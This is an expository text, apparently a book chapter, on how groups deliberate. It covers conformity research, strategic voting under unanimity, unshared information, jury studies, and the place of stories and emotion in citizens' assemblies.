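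Suppose eleven members of a citizens' jury favor a new bypass, and the twelfth, Maria, then agrees. They may have persuaded her that it would reduce traffic more than she had thought. She may still think the bypass is a mistake but be tired of arguing. Or she may have decided that eleven people are unlikely to be wrong, although none of their arguments convinced her. Only persuasion fits the ideal of deciding by argument alone. Deferring to others is often sensible, but it adds nothing to what the group knows, because if five people defer to a sixth, their six votes reflect only one person's judgment.

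### Agreeing with an obvious mistake

The psychologist Solomon Asch ran the classic experiments on conformity in the 1950s. He showed a group of students a line and asked each in turn to say aloud which of three other lines was the same length. All but one of the students were working for Asch and gave the same wrong answer in most rounds. People judging alone almost never made a mistake. The real participants went along with the wrong majority about 37 percent of the time, though about a quarter of them never did.

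Some participants said afterward that they had doubted their own eyesight, and others said they hadn't wanted to stand out. Errors fell sharply when participants wrote their answers privately, which suggests that many had agreed only in public. Errors also fell to about a quarter of the usual level when one other person in the room gave the right answer.

Later researchers have mostly confirmed the effect. Rod Bond and Peter Smith pooled 133 such experiments in 1996 and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s, though it has not disappeared. In 2023, Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader reported the results of repeating the experiment in Switzerland with 210 participants, who gave in 33 percent of the time, or 25 percent when they earned money for correct answers. On political statements, participants gave in 38 percent of the time.

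Asch's participants heard other people's answers without reasons and could not discuss them. His experiments therefore show how strongly a majority can influence people by numbers alone, whereas members of a mini-public with a good facilitator hear reasons and can discuss them. Participants' views become only slightly more alike in deliberative polls, which also suggests that conformity on the scale Asch found is not typical there. But many other forums, unlike deliberative polls, ask members to agree.

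### Voting against your own evidence

A group can also reach a misleading unanimous vote without social pressure. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) built a mathematical model in which requiring a unanimous verdict can make wrongful convictions more likely, even though it lets a single doubtful juror block a conviction.

Suppose, for example, that a defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. Each of three jurors privately receives one clue, which is right 70 percent of the time, and each wants to convict if guilt is more likely than not. They vote once, without talking. The jury convicts if all three vote to convict and acquits otherwise.

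One juror, Paul, has a clue that, taken alone, makes innocence 70 percent likely. His vote makes a difference only if both of the other jurors vote to convict, because otherwise the defendant goes free however Paul votes. If the others vote according to their clues, then whenever Paul's vote matters, two clues point to guilt and one to innocence. His clue cancels out one of theirs, and the remaining clue makes guilt 70 percent likely, so he should vote to convict despite his own clue.

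If every juror always reasoned this way, votes to convict would carry no information, and Paul should go back to trusting his clue. The stable outcome is somewhere in between. Let σ be the probability that a juror whose clue points to innocence votes to convict anyway. Each juror then votes to convict a guilty defendant with probability 0.7 + 0.3σ, and an innocent one with probability 0.3 + 0.7σ. Paul has no reason to prefer either vote when

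0.3 × (0.7 + 0.3σ)² = 0.7 × (0.3 + 0.7σ)²

The left side is the probability, if the defendant is guilty, that Paul's clue points to innocence and both other jurors vote to convict. The right side is the same probability if the defendant is innocent. Solving the equation gives a σ of about 0.31. With six jurors, the squares become fifth powers and σ rises to about 0.65. The table shows the resulting errors.

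| Jury | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| 3 jurors, unanimity, all follow their clues | 3% | 66% |
| 3 jurors, unanimity, strategic voting | 14% | 50% |
| 6 jurors, unanimity, all follow their clues | 0.1% | 88% |
| 6 jurors, unanimity, strategic voting | 19% | 48% |
| 6 jurors, four votes convict, all follow their clues | 7% | 26% |

Doubling the size of the strategic jury raises the rate of wrongful convictions, while requiring only four votes out of six reduces both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals. Under the four-vote rule, nobody gains by voting against their clue. Jurors who want more certainty before they convict will ignore their clues less often, but even if they insist on being 90 percent sure, members of a jury of twelve would still ignore them about half the time.

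This result depends on a model that leaves out communication between jurors and the possibility of a mistrial. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, a 1997 paper, adds both. Criminal juries that need unanimity to convict often also need it to acquit, so a single vote to acquit may hang the jury instead of freeing the defendant. Paul's vote then also matters when both of the others want to acquit, which gives him a reason to vote honestly. The paper identifies general conditions under which jurors do best by voting honestly if everyone else does, and shows that unanimity then leads to fewer errors than any other rule.

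### What happens when people can talk

In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested the theory on groups of three and six people who faced a decision like a jury's. Under a unanimity rule, many voted for the equivalent of a conviction even though their private information pointed to innocence. This roughly matched Feddersen and Pesendorfer's predictions, so the strategic problem arises among real people as well as in theory.

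Pressure to agree is a much less serious problem when people can discuss the decision. In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity in groups with shared interests and groups with conflicting ones. When members couldn't communicate, the rules led to significantly different decisions, as the theory predicts. When they could, the differences shrank considerably and decisions improved under every rule. This makes sense, since members don't have to guess what the others know if they can tell each other.

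Talking was free in that experiment, but in a real forum it takes time and patience. In a later experiment where communication had a cost, the differences between the rules returned, and people kept communicating a lot only when the group's decision had to be unanimous. So discussion can largely solve the strategic problem, but the decision rule may affect whether people discuss enough.

### Facts that never come up

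Discussion also can't help much if people don't mention what they know. Psychologists study this with "hidden profiles", problems in which the facts together point to one answer but each person's share of them points to another. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives a simple example in which three people must decide whether a suspect is guilty.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | All three together |
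|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of guilt | Facts A and B | Facts A and B | Facts A and B | 2 facts |
| Evidence of innocence | Fact C | Fact D | Fact E | 3 facts |
| More evidence points to | Guilt | Guilt | Guilt | Innocence |

If they vote immediately, they will unanimously and sincerely find the suspect guilty. They can get the right answer only by discussing C, D and E.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student body president. The best candidate had eight good points and each of the others had four. In one version, each student read only two of the best candidate's good points, but read all four of a rival's good points and just one of that rival's four bad points. Together, the four students had the complete profiles. Groups still tended to choose whoever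 had the most support before the discussion instead of discovering the best candidate.

Stasser and Titus explain this partly by probability. If four people know a fact, any of them might remember to mention it, but if only one person knows it, the group depends on that person. People also tend to recall and present facts that support the candidate they already prefer. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* adds that groups repeat shared arguments more often and people fail to allow for the repetition, so one fact mentioned by three people can seem like three separate facts.

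In 2012, Lu and colleagues combined the results of 65 hidden-profile studies. Their main finding, cited in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, was that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were scattered among members than when everyone had all of them. They also found that groups mentioned far more shared than unshared facts, by about two standard deviations. Larger groups talked for longer but spent more of that time on what everyone already knew.

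Most of these studies use invented problems and groups of strangers who meet briefly, so the figure of eight probably doesn't carry over to a citizens' assembly that meets for months. The organizers of a mini-public also give everyone the same briefing, so members share many facts that only some of them might otherwise have known, but the briefing can't cover what members know from their own lives. If one member of a panel on bus routes works nights and knows that the last bus leaves before her shift ends, the panel may never hear about it. Myers and Mendelberg cite research suggesting that discussion can focus too heavily on what members of the majority know, so groups may be least likely to consider the experiences that few members share.

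Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of their decisions depended on how much unshared information they discussed, not on how much shared information they discussed. A facilitator may therefore help more by asking "What do you know that nobody has mentioned?" than by summarizing the points of agreement. Disagreement alone may not be enough to reach a good decision. Stasser and Titus expected groups to exchange more facts if their members started out preferring different candidates, but those groups also generally failed to find the best one.

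When a group misses a hidden profile, its members would give the same wrong answer if asked privately. They really do agree, so this is not a false consensus.

### How forums reach agreement

Many groups never vote. The French sociologist Philippe Urfalino describes a common alternative, which he calls decision by apparent consensus. After some discussion, someone proposes a conclusion that seems to have support, then asks or waits to see whether anyone objects. If nobody does, the group has decided. Unlike unanimity, this procedure doesn't require anyone to say yes. Members who are convinced, who defer to people who know more, or who have given up all stay silent.

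Urfalino doesn't regard such decisions as fraudulent. People can reasonably let a proposal through when they think it is second best but not worth blocking. But the group misrepresents them if it reports their silence as agreement. It also takes some courage to object to a conclusion that everyone else seems to accept, as Asch's participants found with much less at stake.

Votes can exaggerate agreement too. In 2004, about 160 citizens in the Canadian province of British Columbia spent most of the year considering how to elect its legislature. On October 23 they chose between two alternatives to the existing system. The single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates, got 123 votes, and a mixed system that adds seats from party lists got 31. The next day they voted 142 to 11 against keeping the existing system, then 146 to 7 to recommend the single transferable vote in a referendum.

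More than 20 people who had preferred the mixed system must therefore have supported the final recommendation. At least four people who had just voted to keep the existing system seem to have supported it too. After months of working together, some of them may have been reluctant to spoil a shared achievement on the last weekend. But a supporter of the mixed system could sincerely prefer the single transferable vote to the status quo, and even a supporter of the status quo might have wanted the public to decide. We can't tell from the totals how many members felt pressure, but the vote of 146 to 7 did overstate how many thought the single transferable vote was the best system. Nobody could have seen this without the earlier votes.

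Consensus may also depend on who chose to take part. Ballangé (2024), in *Should Citizens Trust their Randomly Selected Peers?*, warns of conformism in mini-publics, but also argues that so few people accept the invitation that the panels consist mostly of volunteers inclined toward consensus. If people who dislike compromise stay at home, a panel can easily reach a sincere consensus that the wider public would not.

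### Whether to seek unanimity

The best argument for unanimity is that a majority with enough votes to win can stop listening. If five members of a panel of seven support closing a school, they don't need to answer the other two, parents who would have to drive their children to another town. If all seven must agree, the five have to answer them. Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues also support this argument in *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, using a mathematical model of a committee that can either vote or keep gathering information. In the model, rules closer to unanimity lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions, partly because impatient members find it harder to cut deliberation short.

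Feddersen was less convinced. Chen (2002) quotes him in *Judging the Jury Vote* as saying that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought". One reason for doubt is that people who need every vote may hide awkward facts. If one worried parent can veto the school closure, a supporter who knows that the new bus route is unreliable has more to lose by mentioning it. Chan and colleagues' result concerns how long a committee keeps looking for information, not whether its members share what they already know.

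Requiring unanimity also gives extra power to people who prefer the existing situation or can hold out longest. The next section describes experiments with mock juries that give more direct evidence about how the rule affects discussion. For a mini-public that advises a government, the case for requiring unanimity seems weak, since the government can use a divided recommendation. There is a much stronger case for making the majority answer objections, which a facilitator can insist on under any decision rule.

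### Private ballots and recorded dissent

Organizers can detect false consensus by comparing what people say in front of the group with what they say in private. If 19 members of a panel of 20 raise their hands for a proposal, but only 13 support it in a secret ballot a few minutes later, about six were probably going along with the others. Researchers can make the same comparison with trial juries. *A Jury of One* draws on a National Center for State Courts survey of about 3,500 American jurors, who reported their own opinions and preferred verdicts after their trials. Forums that use the DRI survey already ask members to rank the policy options privately, so comparing these rankings with the group's official recommendation would take almost no extra work.

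A secret ballot protects dissenters less well if the group must be unanimous. Members may not know who voted no, but they know that somebody did and that the group can't finish until that person gives in. Secret ballots work better when the organizers will accept a divided result. The Irish assembly on abortion voted by secret ballot and published the figures, which showed that 64 percent of members supported legal abortion without restriction as to reasons, at least in early pregnancy, and that about a third did not.

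A secret ballot lets people vote for reasons they would be ashamed to defend, whereas in ideal deliberation participants justify their positions to one another. Ballangé argues that the public should trust a mini-public's recommendations only if its deliberations have been open throughout and its members can justify the results to other citizens. Organizers can mostly meet these conditions by holding the discussion in public and keeping only the vote secret. They can also let dissenters publish their reasons next to the majority's, anonymously if they prefer. A government can see from a 13 to 7 vote that the panel disagreed, but it needs the dissenters' reasons to judge whether the majority answered them.

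## What do trial juries show about how groups reason?

Trial juries are useful evidence about how ordinary people deliberate. Jurors decide whether someone goes to prison or pays damages, so they have strong reasons to take the discussion seriously. They also all hear the same evidence, whereas members of a citizens' assembly may arrive knowing very different things about the subject. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 206 studies of deliberating juries published between 1955 and 1999.

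### Three ways to study a jury

Of those studies, 136 used mock juries, whose members read or watch a trial and then deliberate as if the case were real. Researchers can show many groups the same case, change one feature at a time and listen to everything the jurors say. But no defendant's freedom depends on the verdict, and the typical study gave jurors only 30 minutes to deliberate. Mock juries that begin closely divided often fail to agree in that time, while real juries rarely deadlock.

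Other researchers study real trials by asking jurors afterward how the discussion went, or asking the judge which verdict he or she would have reached. These juries decide real cases, but jurors may misremember or flatter themselves, and the judge's answer has no consequences for the defendant.

Recordings of real deliberations avoid both problems, but they are very rare. In 1955, researchers at the University of Chicago taped several federal juries, and the outcry led the federal government and most states to ban access to the jury room. Researchers did later videotape the juries in 50 civil trials in Arizona, between 1998 and 2001. Even with a recording, nobody can rerun the trial with a different jury or a different rule, so it is hard to tell what caused the verdict.

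### Judges and juries on the same cases

The best-known survey, *The American Jury* (Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, 1966), came from the same Chicago project. It compared the verdicts in 3,576 criminal trials with the verdicts the judges said they would have given. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated the comparison with 318 trials from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. In the table, a hung jury counts as half a conviction and half an acquittal.

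| | 1950s trials | 2000–01 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 19% | 19% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 3% | 6% |
| Total agreement | 78% | 75% |

The two sets of figures are very similar, even though the trials were almost 50 years apart. Judges and juries would often agree by chance, however, because both convict most defendants. If they decided independently at these conviction rates, they would still agree in about 61 percent of trials. In the later study, agreement ranged from 64 percent in Washington to 89 percent in Phoenix.

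When juries and judges disagree, it seems to be because jurors want more proof before they convict. Eisenberg and colleagues asked judges to rate the evidence for conviction from 1 to 7. In cases rated from 3 to 5, judges would have convicted 35 defendants whom juries acquitted, and acquitted only 10 whom juries convicted. The numbers were almost the same using jurors' ratings. The researchers found little sign that disagreement was more common in complicated cases, as it should be if jurors were simply confused.

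Kalven and Zeisel also suggested that close cases free jurors to follow values that the law leaves out. *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) re-examines this idea. A jury might acquit partly because it feels sorry for the defendant or dislikes the law. That departs from the judge's instructions, but it isn't clearly a failure of deliberation, since participants in an ideal discussion may question any rule. Agreement with the judge isn't clearly a success either, because nobody knows the correct verdict in most trials, and a judge and jury may both believe the same lying witness.

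### Does the first majority decide the verdict?

Kalven and Zeisel also interviewed jurors from 225 trials to find out how each jury had split on its first vote. The side with a majority on that vote won more than 90 percent of the time. Kalven and Zeisel compared deliberation to developing a photograph, which only brings out a picture that is already there. Devine and colleagues report that in later studies of real and mock juries, the first-vote majority also won about 90 percent of the time.

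Discussion can shape a jury's verdict even when the majority on the first vote prevails. Diamond, Rose and Murphy (2005) point out in *Revisiting the Unanimity Requirement* that juries often talk at length before they vote. For example, three hours of argument might turn an evenly split jury into one that votes nine to three to acquit on its first ballot and then acquits.

Majorities may also win because they have more arguments. In a 1984 experiment, Garold Stasser and colleagues set up mock juries with two-thirds majorities and, in some juries, had two members of the majority argue for the other side. Jurors changed their minds according to how many arguments they heard for each verdict, not how many people had favored it at the start. This is better than siding with the majority because of its size, but the side with more arguments doesn't always have better ones.

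A jury's verdict depends on more than how many jurors initially favor each side. Devine and colleagues combined many studies of six-person juries and found that when four jurors initially favored acquittal, the jury acquitted 79 percent of the time, but when four initially favored conviction, it convicted only 45 percent of the time. Supporters of acquittal probably have an advantage in the argument because they need only raise a reasonable doubt. This advantage may be smaller in real trials. In one study of real juries, 17 of the 24 that split evenly on the first vote convicted.

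Even when discussion changes minds, it can make a verdict worse. In a 1999 experiment, Norbert Kerr and colleagues exposed some mock jurors to damaging publicity about the defendant, which jurors are supposed to ignore. Deliberation almost eliminated the resulting bias when the prosecution's case was weak, but increased it when the case was moderately strong.

### Starting with the evidence or with a vote

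The way a jury begins deliberating may affect how well it reasons. For *Inside the Jury* (1983), Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington showed 69 mock juries the same criminal trial, which had four possible verdicts. They required all twelve members to agree in some juries, ten in others, and eight in the rest.

About 35 percent of the juries went through the evidence thoroughly before voting, 28 percent voted immediately and then argued about the verdicts, and the rest mixed the two approaches. The decision rule influenced their approach. Juries that didn't need unanimity were more likely to vote in the first ten minutes, and they voted often until they had a verdict. Juries that needed unanimity voted later, discussed the evidence more fully and rated their own discussions as more serious. There were four possible verdicts, and 13 of the 69 juries ended with a different outcome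 from the one their initial majority had wanted.

Hastie and colleagues assigned the decision rules at random, so their study is good evidence that requiring unanimity makes discussion more thorough, at least when little is at stake. It is weaker evidence that voting early does harm, since a jury may vote early because its members can tell that they mostly agree.

Experiments on voting give more direct reasons for caution. In 1988, James Davis and colleagues had six-person juries, each evenly split, vote one member at a time. When they voted before any discussion, a juror who favored acquittal but had just heard three guilty votes was five times as likely to switch as similar jurors on juries that voted all at once. Five minutes of discussion protected these jurors, but not those who favored conviction and had just heard three votes to acquit.

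Members of a minority also hold out better if they first talk in a small group together. Kameda and Sugimori (1995) formed six-person mock juries that split four to two over a death sentence. Juries that met as a whole usually chose death. Other juries first talked in two groups of three, with both members of the minority in the same group. None of these juries chose death, and most could not agree. Mini-publics alternate between small groups and full sessions, so the way people are assigned to groups could determine whether an unpopular view lasts until everyone can hear it.

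### Real juries in Arizona

The Arizona recordings are an important check on these experiments because jurors might listen to one another more carefully when the case is real. Diamond and colleagues filmed eight-person civil juries, which needed six votes for a verdict. More than 95 percent of jurors agreed to take part. Lawyers and their clients were much less willing, and the researchers could film only 22 percent of eligible trials. The mix of cases was still typical for the court.

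On the whole, the jurors worked hard. They compared the two sides' accounts, tested them against their own experience and corrected one another's memories. In *The "Kettleful of Law" in Real Jury Deliberations*, Diamond, Murphy and Rose (2012) used the same recordings to dispute the belief that jurors either ignore the judge's legal instructions or find them hopelessly confusing. Devine and colleagues had concluded from earlier research that juries review facts well but seriously misunderstand the law. Most of the Arizona cases were ordinary, such as car accidents, so juries may still struggle when the law is harder.

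Thirty-three juries reached unanimous verdicts on every claim even though they didn't have to. Sixteen outvoted at least one member, and one failed to reach a verdict. On one jury, seven members already had enough votes for a verdict but kept arguing with the eighth, who wanted a larger award, and applauded when she gave in. They had persuaded her with a reason the law doesn't allow jurors to consider. She said she changed her mind because insurance had already covered the plaintiff's medical bills.

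Some juries used the six-vote rule to cut the discussion short. In one case, a lone juror thought the plaintiff was entirely to blame for an accident. The foreperson told him, "no offense, but we are going to ignore you," and he said little from then on. In another, most jurors thought a property owner wasn't liable for a hazard as long as he believed it was safe. The holdout correctly objected that the owner's belief was irrelevant, but the conversation ended once the others saw they had enough votes.

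The researchers found no sign that the holdouts were cranks, which would have made ignoring them less of a problem. The holdouts resembled other jurors in age, education, race, gender and occupation, and they spoke about as much. The judges wrote down their own verdicts while the juries deliberated. In the split cases that the researchers could compare, judges agreed with the majority eight times and with the holdouts six times.

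After the trials, jurors rated their deliberations from 1 to 7.

| | Holdouts | Majority on split juries | Members of unanimous juries |
|---|---|---|---|
| How thoroughly the jury considered everyone's views | 4.9 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| How open-minded the other jurors were | 4.4 | 5.1 | 6.0 |
| How influential they were themselves | 3.4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Losing may explain the holdouts' low ratings, but it can't explain why the winners on split juries also gave lower ratings than members of unanimous juries. The three groups found their cases about equally easy. Hastie and colleagues found the same pattern when they assigned the rules themselves, which makes it more likely that the rule was responsible.

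Diamond and colleagues conclude that civil juries should have to be unanimous. They have good evidence that this would improve the discussion, but much less evidence that it would change verdicts, since they expect the majority would have prevailed in most of these cases anyway. Their recordings also confirm that a unanimous verdict can hide dissent. One foreperson signed for the whole jury although she disagreed with the verdict, saying that her vote didn't matter because only six were necessary.

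### When the verdict is a number

Civil juries often have to decide how much money to award. Schkade and colleagues studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members and found that discussion pushes awards up, which they called a "severity shift". They attribute it to a "rhetorical asymmetry", in which arguments for higher awards have an advantage over arguments for lower ones. For example, a juror who wants to award more can say that the amount has to be large enough for the company to feel it, while one who wants to award less may worry about sounding heartless.

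A higher award could be better, but the merits of each case probably don't explain such a consistent rise. A mini-public that recommends fines or compensation might have the same problem, and its organizers could check by comparing the group's figure with the figures members gave privately before they talked.

### Status and race in the jury room

Since juries have no outside facilitator, they choose one of their own members to lead the discussion. Devine and colleagues report that forepersons tend to be men of higher social status, and that jurors often choose whoever sits at the end of the table or first mentions the need for a foreperson. Jurors choose quickly, with little discussion of merit. The foreperson then does 25 to 35 percent of the talking, while an equal share among twelve people would be about 8 percent. Men and people of higher status also speak more in general.

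Although forepersons speak more than other jurors, Devine and colleagues found no study in which forepersons had disproportionate influence over whether a defendant was liable. Several studies suggest that they do influence the size of damages, perhaps because jurors with no fixed figure in mind are easier to persuade.

The makeup of a jury can also affect how carefully everyone reasons. In *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, Sommers (2006) compared all-white and racially mixed mock juries that deliberated on the trial of a Black defendant. The mixed juries discussed a wider range of information. White jurors cited more facts and made fewer errors on mixed juries than on all-white ones, so Black jurors did not account for all of the difference. The two kinds of jury reached similar verdicts, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Diversity leads to more thorough group decision-making,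 study finds* (2006).

These results suggest that including more kinds of people can improve the information a group uses, even if the newcomers don't supply it. But Sommers studied only 29 juries, all hearing the same case, in which a Black man was accused of injuring white victims. Diversity might matter less in a contract dispute. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and colleagues add in *The Effects of Racial Diversity in Citizen Decision-Making Bodies* that some studies of racial diversity include too few people of color, and others can't separate the effect of race from the effect of opinions people already held.

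### From the jury room to the mini-public

*A Deliberative Democrat in the Jury Room* (Bussu, 2020) describes how an experienced facilitator of mini-publics served on a criminal jury in Britain. Nobody told the jurors how to deliberate. She suggested reviewing the evidence before voting, and the others promptly made her foreperson. After half a day of good-natured discussion they voted, split six to six and began to lose their tempers. She could no longer calm the room as a facilitator would, because everyone knew which side she was on. Discussing what each meant by "beyond reasonable doubt" helped the jurors see why they disagreed, and they eventually reached a verdict by ten votes to two. One juror's account of one trial can't prove much, but it illustrates why mini-publics use facilitators who have no vote.

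Some lessons from juries probably apply to mini-publics with little change. People can feel pressure from a run of votes against them whether discussing a robbery or a carbon tax, so facilitators have good reason to postpone the first vote and have everyone vote at once. The treatment of some Arizona holdouts also strengthens the case for requiring the majority to answer objections.

Other findings depend on the jury's particular task. Jurors mostly decide what happened, such as whether a driver ran a red light. A mini-public on road safety has to decide what should happen, such as how much extra travel time is worth accepting to prevent one death. Facts inform that decision but can't settle it, and researchers have no judge's verdict to compare it with. Members also have no burden of proof to apply when they are unsure, so the advantage that acquittal has in a jury room may have no equivalent.

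Jurors also work under tighter constraints. Unlike members of an advisory panel, they have an added reason to press holdouts, because the court may have to hold the trial again if the jury can't agree. They can't call witnesses, whereas a consensus conference can ask for another expert. When Bussu's jury asked about gaps in the evidence, the court would only repeat what the jurors had already heard.

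Juries may come closer than mini-publics to the ideal of inclusion, because courts order people to serve while mini-publics rely on volunteers. But 27 percent of the 361,300 people whom British courts summoned in 2015 were still excused, and Bussu writes that those who try to avoid serving tend to be professionals.

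## Are stories and emotion departures from good deliberation?

On a strict reading, ideal deliberation requires everyone who discusses a public question to set sympathy aside and decide on the evidence, much as judges often tell jurors to do. Suppose a citizens' jury is considering disability benefits, and one member, Tom, says he lost his payments for three months because the benefits office sent a letter to his old address. He fell behind on his rent before anyone corrected the mistake, and he is close to tears as he describes it. Tom hasn't proposed a policy or given a reason for one. Theorists disagree about whether he has contributed to the deliberation or interrupted it.

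### The dispute over testimony

The strict view, as Bächtiger and colleagues describe it, requires participants to justify their positions extensively, ask whether their own needs and interests can be generalized, and give way to the better argument. Describing a bad experience doesn't meet that standard, because listeners can believe or doubt the speaker but have no inference to check.

In the 1990s the political scientist Lynn Sanders and Iris Marion Young objected that this standard favors people who have been trained to argue. Sanders pointed out that some citizens are better than others at making their case sound reasonable, and that those who are worse at it are usually already disadvantaged. She and Young wanted forums to make room for testimony, in which people describe their own experience. Young also doubted that calm discussion is necessarily honest. She wrote that many academics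 are good at "controlled and measured expression that commands authority". If listeners defer to people who speak this way, banning emotion doesn't ensure that arguments are judged on their merits.

Testimony can also convey facts and interests that arguments leave out. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge and her colleagues argue that if people can't bring up their own interests, a group is more likely to adopt an idea of the common good that overlooks someone. A panel whose members have never claimed benefits could reason soundly about cost and fraud without learning that one lost letter can stop someone's income.

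Later theorists widened the definition of deliberation to meet these objections. John Dryzek would include "argument, rhetoric, humour, emotion, testimony or storytelling, and gossip". Mark Warren goes further and counts any activity through which people in conflict influence each other by communicating. On his account, an angry demonstration contributes to deliberation if it makes people notice unpleasant facts.

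Bächtiger and colleagues warn that such a broad definition risks "concept stretching". If every kind of talk counts as deliberation, researchers can never find that a meeting failed to deliberate, and they can't judge a meeting's quality by whether it was deliberative. They also ask how the group will choose a policy after people have told their stories.

The two sides are closer than they sound. Even Warren does not count manipulative speech as deliberation. Young wanted narrative to add to argument, not replace it, and expected participants to demand reasons from one another. In his later work, Habermas accepted all forms of communication as material for deliberation, but thought that people must then work out which of the claims they can defend. For example, a group can assess the moral claims behind an angry protest, but would struggle to assess them by protesting angrily. Nearly everyone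 in this dispute would let Tom tell his story, but they disagree about what the others have to do with it afterward.

### Who tells stories, and how others respond

The sociologists Francesca Polletta and John Lee (2006) studied the stories New Yorkers told in small online groups that discussed how to rebuild lower Manhattan after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Stories tended to draw replies, though a sympathetic reply doesn't show that others took the story into account. Stories also helped people work out what they wanted and put forward unfamiliar views.

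Polletta and Lee also found that people told fewer stories when an issue seemed technical. This could put some participants at a disadvantage, because people can disagree about whether an issue is technical. For example, a wheelchair user's account of trying to get through a station entrance can show that its width is not just a question for engineers.

Polletta (2007), in *Just Talk*, adds that participants in public deliberation after the attacks had different ideas from the organizers about what good talk looks like. Those ideas helped them refine their opinions and agree across their differences. The participants also saw less conflict between deliberating and advocating a cause than theorists do.

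The evidence on who tells stories only partly supports Sanders and Young. In a 2018 study of mock juries, Feller found that people whom others saw as lower in status were keener to support their opinions with personal experience. But at EuroPolis, most participants told at least one story, and highly skilled participants also used personal experiences to support their arguments. Gerber and colleagues therefore conclude that the usual contrast between rational discourse and storytelling may be misleading. Allowing stories doesn't by itself cancel the advantage of skilled speakers, since they can use stories as well as rational argument.

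### Conversations between former enemies

The political scientist Jürg Steiner and his colleagues studied storytelling in much harder conditions, recording discussions between former guerrillas and former paramilitaries in Colombia, between Serbs and Bosniaks in Bosnia, and between police officers and residents of poor neighborhoods in Brazil. They wanted to see how such conversations develop on their own, so the moderators did not steer them toward good deliberation.

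Coders using the DQI score each speech separately, but Steiner's team followed the conversation from one speaker to the next. They looked for "deliberative transformative moments", when the conversation rises from a low level of deliberation to a high one or falls back. At a high level, people listen to one another and develop a topic together. At a low level, they insult one another, or each says something unrelated to what came before.

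Personal stories sometimes raised a discussion from a low level of deliberation to a high one. For example, an ex-guerrilla might have a ready answer to an argument about paramilitary violence, but probably has none to a former paramilitary who explains that he joined at sixteen because his family had no food. Stories could also lower the level of discussion, for instance by reviving a grievance or leading away from the topic. Later research by Rousiley Maia and colleagues found that both stories and reasons were important in the better moments of discussion.

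This method shows the order of events more clearly than a total score does, but it doesn't prove that one event caused another. A discussion that improved after a story might have improved anyway. Coders also have to judge what counts as "high" and "low". The participants had agreed to meet with the other side, which many people in their position would refuse to do.

### Two small studies of opinion change

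Stories may improve a conversation without changing anyone's opinion. Goyal and colleagues cite the EuroPolis finding that reasons changed opinions and a small Japanese study in which personal experiences changed them, but both studies had mixed results.

The first study, *Deliberative and non-deliberative persuasion* (Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2014), examined whether participants at EuroPolis moved toward the better-justified position or the one they heard most often. Gerber's thesis contains an earlier version with detailed figures. In each of 13 small groups, coders found the best-justified statement on each side of two questions about immigration. They counted an anecdote as a weak justification if the speaker didn't connect it to a conclusion.

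One question was whether to legalize irregular immigrants or send them home. Supporters of legalization made the better-justified case in seven groups, and opponents did in two. After adjusting for earlier opinions, participants in the seven groups ended up about 0.8 points more favorable to legalization than everyone else on a 0–10 scale, and those in the two groups ended up about 0.7 points less favorable. Repeating a position made no detectable difference.

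The other question was whether the EU or national governments should control immigration policy, and the results were reversed. Justification had no detectable effect, but opinions followed whichever position people voiced more often. The share of statements in favor of EU control ranged from 37.5 percent in one group to 87 percent in another. In the researchers' model, a gap that large is associated with a difference of about two points in final opinions, more than twice the effect of better justification on the first question.

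The second study took place in 2019 in Shizuoka, Japan, where 65 residents met in eight groups to discuss who should have a say in restarting a nuclear power plant. Researchers coded about 4,200 statements. A quarter gave a reason, but only 99, or about 2 percent, included a personal experience, such as a visit to the plant or a power cut after the 2011 earthquake. In groups where personal experiences made up a larger share of the talk, participants changed their opinions more about whether to leave the decision to the usual authorities and less about the national interest. The share of personal experiences had no detectable effect on opinion change about how much weight to give the areas near the plant. The share of statements giving reasons had no clear effect on opinion change on any of these issues.

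These results are much too fragile to show that stories persuade people better than reasons do. The number of personal experiences ranged only from 9 to 16 per group, while the total number of statements ranged from 271 to 854. So a high share of stories mostly meant that a group had made fewer statements. That total depended partly on how often listeners interjected, because each interjection split a remark in two. Groups with a high share of stories also gave a high share of reasons, and eight groups are too few to separate the effects of the two. The researchers also measured how far opinions moved but not in which direction, so the results can't show whether listeners moved toward the storyteller's view.

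The two studies are compatible, because one measured which side had the better-justified case and the other measured how common personal experiences were. Together they suggest that what changes opinions depends on the question. The much larger study by Goyal and colleagues can't settle this, because it counted anecdotes as justification.

### Empathy, anger and anxiety

Many emotions rest on beliefs that people can check, so emotion is not the opposite of reasoning, as its critics in politics often assume. If Tom is angry because the benefits office ignored his calls, the others can ask whether it did and whether anger is a fair response. Dryzek accepts emotional appeals only if the emotions can in the end be rationally justified. Tom's anger could meet that condition, but anger at a neighbor for claiming money she is entitled to would not.

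Empathy can also help people meet the ideal of considering a policy from the standpoint of everyone it affects, which is difficult if they can't imagine other people's lives. In 2021 Lala Muradova found that storytelling encouraged people in deliberative forums to take others' perspectives when it was combined with factual argument. The factual argument matters because people can empathize with one person, such as Tom, and forget others they haven't met, such as a landlord who may also have been waiting for his rent.

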